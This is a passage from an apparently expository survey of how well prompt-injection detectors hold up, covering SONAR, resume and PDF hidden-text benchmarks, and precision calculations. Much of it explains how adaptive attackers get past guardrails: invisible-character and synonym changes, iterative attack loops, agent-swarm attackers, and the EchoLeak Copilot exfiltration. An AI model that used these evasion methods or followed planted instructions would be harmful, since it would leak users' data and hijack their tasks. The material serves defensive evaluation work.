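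If the user asks for a summary of a report, a sentence about revenue neither supports nor contradicts that request, but an instruction to abandon the summary contradicts it and becomes a seed. Step 3 is meant to catch the harmless-looking sentences around the instruction. Without it, one type of attack succeeded 25.5% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 1.4% for the full method. SONAR kept all four types of attack below 2% on that model. On programming questions in another benchmark, 15% of attacks succeeded, still fewer than with the other defences tested.

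SONAR deletes text from every document longer than one sentence, even a clean one. Scores on clean texts fell by 2.5 to 5.5 points across five models, which Datta and colleagues consider negligible. The real loss may be larger, because the texts averaged only 2.2 sentences, so one deletion could remove about half of a text, and the score measured whether the answer addressed the task, not whether its facts were right. If SONAR deleted the pressure limit from Li's pump manual, the model could still write a fluent summary and score well.

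SONAR could do more damage to long documents. If suspicion scores followed a bell curve, about 7% of sentences would exceed the threshold by chance, or about 20 in a clean document of 300 sentences. The published algorithm also removes everything between the first and last seeds, so if these were on the first and last pages, it would delete nearly the whole document. SONAR therefore seems better suited to short search results and messages than to reports.

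### Must an attacker choose between hiding and evading?

ResumeShield's detector missed four of the 72 attacks, and all four were paraphrased instructions in plain view. Barach describes a *concealment dilemma* for attackers who reword an instruction to avoid the pattern list. If they hide the instruction, the checks for hidden content will catch it, and if they leave it visible, a recruiter may read it.

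The argument works for Barach's test files because the detector covered every hiding method in them, but real detectors have gaps. ResumeShield doesn't yet handle PDF or Word files, which have their own hiding places. It checks only styling rules written directly on an element, so it could miss text hidden by a rule in a separate style sheet. Its character check covers Unicode's formatting category, which doesn't include variation selectors. An attacker who uses any of these gaps can both hide the text and avoid detection.

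The dilemma also assumes that somebody reads the page. People may never look at a web page that an agent fetches or at a long tool description, and a busy recruiter may read only the model's summary of a resume. Visible text can also look harmless. Some tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests presented an attack as a compliance requirement, and an invented qualification in ordinary black type looks like any other line of a resume. Barach leaves invented qualifications out of scope, as a question of truthfulness rather than injection.

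An attacker therefore faces this dilemma when sending an instruction to a careful reader in a format that existing defenses cover well. The dilemma offers little protection to an agent that browses the web unsupervised.

### Sending a case to a person

A reviewer can consider why the text is there, but sees only the cases that the system passes on. Some systems send a person any answer the model is uncertain about. Yao and colleagues tested this with a confidence threshold meant to flag about 5% of normal answers. On the three language models, the threshold missed 36% to 73% of the wrong answers caused by a simple planted note, and 95% to 100% when the note also claimed to be certain. Evidence of hidden text is a better reason for a review, because the attacker can't remove it just by changing the wording.

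When a reviewer approves an agent's action, the approval should cover only the exact message and recipient. Dongol gives the example of a user approving a reply to an email. If the approval allows any one message, a planted instruction can make the agent use it to send private data before sending the real reply.

Automatically rejecting flagged resumes would be unfair even with a good detector. About one in seven resumes flagged by Zhang and colleagues' rule-based detector contained no deliberate manipulation. Barach notes that unusual formatting often comes from the templates and tools available to an applicant, so false alarms are unlikely to affect everyone equally. Even when a resume does contain hidden instructions, the applicant may not be to blame. Akdemir and Levy mention outside tools that add such text without the applicant's permission, as well as people who are simply desperate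 for work. They would rather make the attack fail than punish the applicant.

Risk scores can make harmless oddities look worse than they are. ResumeShield starts with the weight of the most serious finding and then updates the score r for each further finding of weight w:

r → r + w(1 − r)/2

The detector labels a file malicious at a score of 0.70. Barach says weak signals can't add up to this top rating under the formula, but the formula only makes them add up more slowly. For example, eleven findings with a hypothetical weight of 0.2 each would score 0.72. A template that leaves the same harmless trace on every page could push a file past the threshold if the detector counts each trace separately.

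The system should therefore keep the original file and show the reviewer the flagged words beside the rendered page. Before calling a case manipulation, Zhang and colleagues' reviewers confirmed that the text was at the reported place, that a person would struggle to see it, and that it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence the screening. The reviewer shouldn't rely on a model's summary of the file, since the hidden text may have affected the summary too.

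The employer should then give the applicant a copy of the evidence and a chance to explain it or send a clean resume. Meanwhile, the employer can assess the visible resume on its merits. If the applicant hid the text on purpose, the employer can decide separately how that affects the application.

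## Measuring a detector before relying on it

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic does. If the files are otherwise similar, this doesn't affect recall or the false-positive rate, but it makes precision look much better than it will be in use. A defender therefore has to recalculate precision using the share of attacks expected where the detector will run.

### Calculating precision

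Suppose a system receives N files and a share p of them contain attacks. A detector with recall R flags pRN attacks. If its false-positive rate is F, it also flags (1 − p)FN harmless files. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

The table applies this formula to a detector that catches 95% of attacks:

| Share of files that are attacks | F = 5% | F = 1% | F = 0.1% |
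|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 68% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 16% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 49% |

As a rough guide, half of a detector's alarms will be real when its false-positive rate roughly equals the share of files that are attacks. That rate is hard to achieve on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about one in 124,000 pages in Common Crawl. If a detector caught every one and flagged only one harmless page in a thousand, more than 99% of its alarms would still be false.

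Researchers rarely test how a detector's precision changes with the share of attacks in its input. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs of an attack in an agent's tool calls. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One of the detectors they built had an AUROC of 0.879, but if attacks made up 2% of sessions, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every real one.

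### The CrackedPDFs benchmark

In July 2026, Thienpreecha and Subramanian released CrackedPDFs, a set of 29,322 PDFs for testing whether a detector can find hidden instructions before text extraction discards the evidence. A program generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and made altered versions of them. The set has 9,774 files with hidden instructions and 19,548 harmless ones. The hidden text is white, faint, tiny, off the page or set not to display, and some of it is meant to make the model leak data or slant a summary.

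The benchmark has several safeguards against misleadingly high scores:

- **Paired controls.** Each injected file has a harmless altered copy made from the same document. A detector can't tell them apart by recognising the document or its template.
- **A grouped split.** All versions of a document go into either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a detector could do well by remembering pages from training.
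- **Shuffled labels.** The researchers assigned the labels at random and trained the detectors again. The main detector's AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.507, about the same as guessing.
- **A shortcut audit.** They checked whether the models relied on words that the generator had left in the files.

A simple model that used only word counts, weighted by how rare each word is, got a perfect score on the test set. But the audit found that some of the model's strongest evidence came from artificial phrases, including a fixed marker that the generator had put around every hidden instruction so that the researchers could check that it was there. A real attacker wouldn't include these phrases, so the perfect score is a poor guide to how the model would do in use.

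This is *shortcut learning*, in which a model learns a cue that separates the two groups in one dataset but has nothing to do with what makes a file an attack. Shuffling the labels can't detect it, because the shuffle also breaks the link between the markers and the labels, so even a model that relied entirely on markers would perform no better than chance. Shuffling is better at catching mistakes such as including test files in the training set.

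### What the detectors scored

The paper's main measure is *F1*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high. The test set had 973 injected files and 1,946 harmless ones:

| Detector | What it used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | Extracted text, including the markers | 1.000 |
| Combined detector | PDF structure and text without the markers | 0.960 |
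| Structure only, XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Rules | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Structure only, logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |

A third of the test files were attacks, so a program that flagged every file would have a precision of one third, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. The logistic regression classifier's F1 was no better than that. PromptGuard's was worse because it caught only 25.2% of the attacks, although its scores imply that about 86% of its alarms were real. F1 alone does not show whether a detector flags almost nothing or almost everything.

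The combined detector caught 971 of the 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 harmless files. Its recall was therefore 99.8% and its false-positive rate 4.0%. On the test set, its precision was 971 out of 1,049, or about 93%. If only 1% of files were attacks, the formula gives:

(0.01 × 0.998) / (0.01 × 0.998 + 0.99 × 0.040) ≈ 0.20

In a batch of 10,000 files, the detector would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks but also flag about 400 harmless files. Four out of five alarms would be false, even with an F1 of 0.960.

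If the detector used the same threshold in both tests, almost all of the 78 false alarms were on the altered harmless copies in the paired test. The detector scored the injected file higher than its harmless copy in all 973 pairs, but it classified only 95.9% of the 1,946 files correctly, making 79 or 80 mistakes. Two of these were missed attacks, so at least 77 were false alarms on the altered copies. The detector therefore wrongly flagged about 8% of the altered copies and almost none of the other harmless files.

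The 20% precision therefore depends on half the harmless files being altered copies. Precision would be about 11% if all of them were altered copies, and could be about 90% if none were. The paper doesn't explain how the generator altered the harmless copies, so readers can't easily tell which real files those copies resemble.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also tested the combined detector on types of attack that they had left out of its training. It did well on several but failed on *steganographic acrostics*, which spread a message across ordinary-looking text. The detector scored the injected file above its harmless copy in only 42.4% of these pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With *microglyph steganography*, another way of hiding a message, it ranked every pair correctly but still had a low F1. The injected files scored higher than their own harmless copies, but not high enough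 to stand out from the other harmless files.

The paper states that it doesn't cover scanned documents, attackers who adapt, or ordinary real-world PDFs. The combined detector far outperformed the structure-only models, which suggests that much of its success came from the text. The train-test split kept related documents together, but the paper doesn't report doing the same for the hidden messages, so some of the test wording may also have appeared in the training data.

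### Choosing the harmless files

Other research also finds that the false-alarm rate depends on which harmless examples are in the test. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests, the detector with an AUROC of 0.879 wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, its precision would be 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult.

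The difficult cases in *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) are harmless prompts about security. The best detector had an F1 of 0.988 on its own test set, yet it flagged 31% of 872 such prompts from public collections and 48% of another 600 written to be hard. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data to fix this, the rate on the hard prompts fell to 0.1%, but the rate on the public ones stayed at 31%. The added prompts resembled the hard prompts much more than the public ones.

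Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem either. About a third of the difficult prompts scored above 0.9 out of 1, as high as many real attacks. Shire and Kim found no threshold at which any of the three detectors they trained kept an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the public prompts. They chose these prompts to cause false alarms, so a normal service should expect a rate much lower than 31%, though a company that answers security questions could come close to it.

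Murray's test of PhantomLint on conference papers found a false-positive rate of 0.09%. This is a better guide to normal use because the papers were real. If 1% of papers had hidden prompts and PhantomLint caught 90% of them, its precision would be about 91%. But the false-positive rate is based on only three false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.27%, which would lower precision to 77%. Neither precision figure would necessarily apply to invoices or scanned forms.

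### Shortcuts in other datasets

Shortcut learning also occurs outside generated PDFs. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts. Under the usual method, in which every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin instead excluded one dataset at a time from training and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

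One reason is that six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. A classifier could therefore often label a prompt correctly by recognising which dataset it came from, regardless of what the prompt asked for. This was easy to do, since a separate classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. But Fomin also found a 12.5-point gap on datasets that contained both attacks and harmless prompts, so the one-sided datasets were only part of the cause. Common remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

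Removing a shortcut after finding it may not help much. Abbasi and colleagues trained a word-count model on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions. The model's strongest evidence that a session was harmless was the token "2026", which appeared in 74% of ordinary sessions and under 5% of attacked ones. Removing all the digits barely changed its near-perfect score, because many other words from the generator's templates carried the same information. On AgentDojo, the same kind of model had an AUROC of 0.520, close to chance. The combined detector in CrackedPDFs may have a similar weakness. Its creators removed the known markers from its text, but the generator could have left other traces.

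The shortcut may also be easy for an attacker to change. Some of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors relied on the length of tool results. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%.

A public benchmark is especially misleading if a detector was trained on part of it. PIGuard, which was trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, caught 95.1% of the BIPIA attacks in Liu's tests but almost none of the AgentDojo attacks at the same false-positive rate. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. That didn't help PIGuard detect them inside tool results. It caught 52.1% of the results that contained one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the results that contained one of the other nine.

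The fifteen detectors' ranking by recall on BIPIA had almost no relation to their ranking on AgentDojo, with a rank correlation of 0.01 (1 would mean the same order). Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench, even though the two benchmarks use different formats. A published false-positive rate on similar data is therefore probably a better guide than a published recall figure.

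### What a clean sample can miss

Measuring recall on real files is harder because nobody knows how many attacks they contain. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of the 61,151 resumes that neither of their detectors had flagged, they found no hidden manipulation, but the detectors could still have missed many cases.

Suppose a share q of the unflagged resumes contain manipulation. The chance that a random sample of n contains none is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the highest value of q that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

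(1 − q)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so q ≈ 0.03

For samples larger than about 30, 3/n is a quick approximation. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who might conclude that a particular complication never happens because they haven't had one yet.

Three per cent of 61,151 is about 1,800 resumes, more than twice the roughly 724 real cases that the two detectors found. If the detectors missed 1,800, they caught less than 30% of the manipulated resumes, and about 4% of applicants hid text rather than about 1%. The 1,800 is an upper limit, and the true number missed may be far lower.

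A larger sample would help. If reviewers checked about 250 unflagged resumes and found no attacks, they could be fairly confident that the detectors had missed fewer attacks than they had caught. Confirming that the detectors caught at least 90% would take about 2,300 unflagged resumes, again with no attacks found. Checking that many files by hand would be slow, so most defenders will also need to plant attacks in files and count how many the detectors catch. This measures recall only for the kinds of attack they plant.

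### A test procedure

The following steps test a detector against fixed attacks. Attackers who know the detector and adapt to it need a separate test.

1. **Collect real harmless files.** Take them from the system that the detector will protect. Include difficult cases, such as security articles, scanned pages with a text layer and unusual templates, but report their results separately. Use some of the files to set the threshold and the rest to measure false alarms. A test of 3,000 files with no false alarms supports a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less. For an agent, also count how many tasks the false alarms would stop.

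2. **Make matched controls.** Use the same software to make an attacked copy and a harmless copy of each file. The harmless copy should have a legitimate use of the same carrier, such as an image description or a searchable text layer. A second control can show the planted instruction in plain view, to check whether the detector responds to the wording or the concealment. Label the results by comparing them with the clean version. Liu did this because AgentDojo splits long text across lines, so a search for the exact planted words can fail.

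3. **Train a simple word-count model on the same files.** If it does nearly as well as the real detector, look for a shortcut before trusting either score. The test set may need new wording or files from another source.

4. **Hold out hiding methods and sources.** Train the detector without one hiding method, test it on that method, and repeat for the others. Do the same with whole datasets. For a detector made of fixed rules, ask someone who hasn't seen the rules to choose the methods. Liu and Ming's scanner recognises all 25 of the PDF methods they collected, but they wrote its rules for those methods. The same collection would be a much harder test for somebody else's scanner.

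5. **Report the results by carrier.** Give the number of files and the recall for each one, because a good average can hide a complete failure. Vary the length of the hidden text too. In Liu and Ming's tests, the AI service Kimi removed most hidden paragraphs but often let through a few hidden characters at the end of a visible line.

6. **Calculate precision for several attack rates.** If nobody knows how common attacks are, try 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Multiply the false-positive rate by the number of files that arrive each day to find out whether reviewers could keep up.

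7. **Give the files to the model.** Run each attack with and without the detector, and give the model the harmless copy as well. Record what the model does in each case, using a definition of success chosen beforehand.

Liu and Ming show how to do the last step carefully. They counted an attack on a summary as successful only if the model presented the hidden claim as part of the document. A warning about hidden text didn't count. They also ran matched controls 1,260 times across seven services, and the hidden claim or answer never appeared, so the models weren't guessing it.

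Each attack was run ten times because a model may give different answers to the same file. Even ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty, since eight successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

For instruction injection, the most useful measure is the share of all attacks that the detector misses and the model then follows. A detector with 90% recall might miss only attacks that the model doesn't follow, or it might miss the ones that work best. For data injection, the test should compare the model's answer, such as the score it gives a resume, with and without the hidden material.

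## Testing against attackers who know the detector

A fixed test set measures how well a detector handles attacks that people wrote without knowing about the detector. Several detectors that did well on such attacks have failed against adaptive attackers, who revise an attack after each attempt.

### Why evasion is possible

An attacker needs text that the detector scores as harmless but the target model still follows. Such text often exists because the detector and the model are separate programs. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) point to differences between the two in training data and in how much text they can take in (*Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*). A small detector may not recognise a misspelled or oddly encoded instruction that a much larger model can still interpret.

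Cleaning the text can narrow this gap, but an attacker's instruction can also look like ordinary business writing. Many of the successful attacks collected in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) did, and some resembled company procedures. A detector that reads only the text can't check whether a procedure exists. With a lower threshold, it would catch more of these attacks but also flag more real procedures.

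### How an attacker searches

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. **Propose** several versions of the attack.
2. **Score** each one by how close it came to working.
3. **Select** the most promising.
4. **Revise** the method using what those attempts revealed, and start again.

A person, a language model or a mathematical procedure can do the proposing. How quickly the loop makes progress depends on what the attacker can observe:

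| What the attacker gets | Effect on the search |
|---|---|
| The detector's full workings | The attacker can calculate which changes lower the score |
| A score for each attempt | The attacker can tell that a blocked attempt was an improvement |
| Only "blocked" or "allowed" | A near miss looks the same as a complete failure, so the search takes more attempts |
| Nothing | The attacker has to practise on another system and hope that the result carries over |

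Anyone can download Protect AI's detectors, Prompt Guard and PIGuard, so an attacker can practise on an exact copy without the defender finding out.

### Changing characters and words

Hackett and colleagues tested six detectors on 476 prompt injections and 78 *jailbreaks*, prompts in which the user tries to make a model produce something it should refuse. They altered the prompts with twelve kinds of character change, such as adding invisible characters or replacing letters with digits. They also used eight word-level methods. Most of these estimate which words have the largest effect on the detector, then replace or misspell them.

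The table gives the share of prompt injections that each detector classified as harmless, averaged over the methods of each type. The sixth detector, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, covers only jailbreaks, and it missed 73% of them after character changes and 65% after word-level changes.

| Detector | Missed unaltered | Missed after character changes | Missed after word-level changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41% | 72% | 63% |
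| Protect AI v1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI v2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

No detector in the table did well on both types. Meta's detector was barely affected by the word-level changes but missed most attacks with altered characters, while Protect AI v2 had the opposite weakness. Azure and Protect AI v1 missed many injections even without alterations, so the changes may explain only part of their high rates.

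Hiding the text in variation selectors after an emoji evaded every detector every time. However, an attack that evades a detector may still fail to affect the model it protects. Here that model was GPT-4o-mini, which followed instructions in tag characters only 0.1% of the time in Graves's tests. Hackett and colleagues checked that altered prompts still worked, but say this needs more rigorous measurement.

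### What cleaning the text would prevent

Hackett and colleagues didn't measure how much cleaning the text first would help. The following predictions are based on how each of the twelve changes works:

| Change | What would undo it |
|---|---|
| Tag characters, variation selectors, zero-width characters | Removing invisible characters |
| Full-width letters | NFKC normalisation |
| Look-alike letters | Unicode's table of confusable characters, in most cases |
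| Accented vowels, underlining made from accents | Removing accents from a copy used only for detection |
| Spaces between letters | Joining single letters, though this may lose the gaps between words |
| Upside-down letters, digits in place of letters | A table of known substitutes |
| Reversed text | Checking the text in both directions |
| Missing letters | No standard method |

NFKC normalisation alone would reliably undo only one of the twelve changes. Removing invisible characters would undo three, including the two most successful on average against prompt-injection detectors. Removing them would help Protect AI v2 most, because hidden emoji text and tag characters were the only character changes that often got past it.

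Cleaning does not undo synonym substitutions, because the altered text is ordinary writing. The word-level results therefore better indicate how a detector would perform after the earlier checks in a well-built system.

### Adaptive attacks on four detectors

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published adaptive attacks on twelve defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

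Four of the twelve defenses were detectors. These were Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor. The researchers tested them on 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal from AgentDojo. One language model proposed attacks, and another rated each attempt from 1 to 10 based on how the agent responded. The attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score, and could make up to 800 attempts per combination.

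The first four columns of figures are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The median covers only the combinations where an attack eventually worked.

| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median attempts | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
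| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

PIGuard gave the most protection, but it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard had little effect on either ordinary tasks or attacks. Protect AI appears to have made GPT-5 Mini less safe, but the researchers left out some attack goals when testing it, so its figures aren't fully comparable with the others.

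Without a detector, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested only the fixed attack could have added any detector, measured an attack success rate of zero and wrongly credited the detector.

Nasr and colleagues also beat DataSentinel, the detector that checks whether a planted test instruction still works. Their attacker trained by trial and error until it could redirect the target model to a different task while keeping the test instruction working.

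### The human contest

The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text for an agent to find in a tool's results, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again. Between them, they beat every challenge.

People and the automated attack both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the automated attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the automated attack had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the automated attack succeeded more often than the other two.

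The share of individual submissions that succeeded is a poor measure of a detector. In the PromptGuard challenge, this share was higher with the detector than without it on five of six models. Participants may have learned from earlier attempts, and some made many more submissions than others.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks but can't make a system robust. They say adding more detectors doesn't solve the problem either, though their main experiments tested each defence separately. They also argue that testing can never prove a defence secure, because when testers fail to break it, that result depends on how hard they tried.

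### Stronger attackers and stronger models

Models have improved since then. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that recent Gemini models and some Claude models follow fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from another public contest. In November 2026, the researchers tested whether a stronger automated attacker could still succeed.

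The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and can look up one another's best attempts. Each agent gets 20 attempts, for a total of 320. The test has 100 scenarios, each with a planted instruction for the target model to make a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as logging somebody's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. An attack succeeds only if the model calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

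The study measures the *attack resistance rate* (ARR), the share of scenarios in which every attack attempt fails. ARR@150 counts only the first 150 attempts. The attack success rate is 100% minus the ARR.

| Target model | ARR@150, Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking | ARR@150, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking | ARR@150, Gemini 4 Argon attacking | ARR after all attempts, Gemini 4 Argon attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
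| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 70% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 7% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 7% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 6% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon would have seemed completely resistant if the researchers had used only the weaker attackers. When another copy of the model attacked it, it failed in 13 of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 by the end. A resistance rate therefore means little unless the attacker's strength and the number of attempts are also reported.

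These figures describe models rather than detectors, because the researchers switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and other outside defences. The harmless goals make the test harder for the model. It might refuse to send a password to a stranger because that is obviously dangerous, but it has no such reason to refuse to log a blood pressure reading.

A smaller test left all the outside defences on. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 AgentDojo scenarios, making about 25 attempts at each, and succeeded in six (7.5%). In the main test, the same attacker succeeded against the same model in about 89% of scenarios within 150 attempts. The defences may account for some of this difference, but the number of attempts and the attacker's goals also differed between the tests.

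### A production system with several safeguards

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw of the same name in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. An outsider could make Copilot leak internal information by sending an employee one email. The attack worked if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they never opened it or clicked on anything.

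Microsoft had a classifier to detect this kind of attack, but it missed the email because the email's instructions read like a normal business request to the recipient. Two later safeguards were supposed to keep Copilot's answers from sending data outside the company, but the researchers found a gap in each.

Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both made it public in June. It had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. The case shows that an adaptive attack can get past a commercial detector and the safeguards behind it, but not how often criminals attempt this.

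### Do attacks cost too much?

Defenders can reply that the attacker's search takes a lot of resources, that they can hide the detector's scores, that they can notice repeated attempts, or that several different checks are harder to evade than one. Researchers have tested the first two claims on prompt-injection detectors. The main measurements for the last two come from jailbreaks and from attempts to make a chatbot reveal secrets, so they are weaker evidence about hidden content.

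Detectors make attacks harder, but often not by much. In Nasr and colleagues' tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro, detectors raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46. A program can easily make 46 attempts, and an attacker may be able to reuse a successful version on many victims.

Rewording an injection to evade a detector can also make it less effective. Biswas had a language model write four paraphrases of each of 91 injections and kept the one that the detector scored lowest. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 59% of the originals and 99% of these paraphrases. But the injections' success rate against a small Qwen model fell from 38.5% for the originals to 15.4% for the paraphrases, probably because the softer wording made the instruction less clear to the model.

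This protection is limited because Biswas chose the paraphrases only by their detector scores. An attacker who also checks the target's response can discard versions that no longer work, as Nasr and colleagues' program did. Even in Biswas's simple test, about one injection in six or seven both evaded the detector and succeeded.

### Does hiding the scores help?

Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, not a score. Hackett and colleagues used Protect AI v2, which does return scores, to estimate which words mattered most, then used those estimates to attack Azure. The average evasion rate for prompt injections across the eight word-level methods rose from about 64% to 70%. The estimates therefore gave the attacker a small advantage, which was available from a public detector even though Azure hid its scores.

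Keeping other details secret can help too. MELON, another defence that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the model a second time with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. On Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about this check and 95% when it did. Kurakin and colleagues found that hiding the target model's reasoning had a similar effect. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, ARR@150 was 73% with the reasoning hidden and 61% with it visible.

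Keeping a detector's workings secret is worthwhile because it affects users little. But an attacker succeeded most of the time without knowing how MELON worked, so secrecy can't be the main defence.

### Can a defender notice repeated attempts?

In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that groups similar requests and judges each group as a whole. The attackers learned only whether each request was blocked. Against a classifier that judged requests one at a time, two existing attacks succeeded 77% and 80% of the time. Grouping reduced these rates to 0% and 9%.

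The researchers then adapted the attacks to the grouping, and their success rates rose to 97–100%. Some of these tests favoured the attacker, who had the defence's own settings. The researchers also showed that an attacker could make the defence block ordinary users who asked about a chosen topic.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar method for spotting repeated attempts to extract a system prompt. With hidden content, the defender may never see the attacker's attempts. Someone preparing a malicious CV can practise on a downloaded detector and submit only the final version. Monitoring is more useful for a closed detector, where the attacker has to practise on the company's service.

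### Do several different checks work better?

Munirathinam argues that evading all of a system's independent signals at once is harder for an attacker than evading a stronger version of one signal. This is reasonable, but the benefit depends on whether the signals miss different attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two checks that judge the same input. If they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of attacks, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that gets past both is:

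p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two checks each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent, 4% of attacks get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% get past both. The second check still helps, but much less than a defender would expect from multiplying the two miss rates.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven jailbreak safeguards on two older open models. The same harmful requests tended to get past different safeguards. For every pair of safeguards, the overlap was statistically indistinguishable from the overlap between two runs of one attack on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered whatever the defence. The attacker tailored its prompts to each safeguard, so these correlations can't be used in the formula, but they don't support assuming that different kinds of safeguard fail independently.

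One of the seven safeguards, a classifier, provided most of the protection. It reduced one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six made no clear difference. With a different kind of attack, 19% of attempts got past the classifier. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83% of the harmless prompts in a deliberately difficult test, so extra layers can block harmless prompts even when they add little protection.

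Other results are more favourable to layering. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had an automated attacker try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's system prompt, making ten attempts per round. A phrase filter combined with a language-model classifier failed at round 39, and every other defence that relied on a model failed within 300 rounds. When the researchers combined these defences, only 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked anything and, judging by the scores, none revealed a complete secret.

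A fixed filter that blocked any chatbot answer containing text from the system prompt did even better, with no leaks in 15,000 attempts, whether used alone or with the other defences. But the scoring also looked for exact text, so an answer that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The attacker was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several of the researchers work for a company that sells AI testing.

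*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) also found that checking both the input and the output gave the lowest attack success when the attacker had ten attempts. Most of the advantage over an input check alone came from the output check. An attacker who has disguised an instruction still needs the model to do something harmful, and that may be easier to recognise than the disguised instruction.

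An attacker who rewords an instruction still has to hide it from readers (Barach's concealment dilemma). This suggests that a classifier should also work well alongside a check for hidden text, but none of these layering experiments tested that combination.

### Running an adaptive test

A developer can adapt these methods to test a detector before attackers do. As in a test with fixed attacks, an attempt should count as successful only if the detector misses it and the model then follows it.

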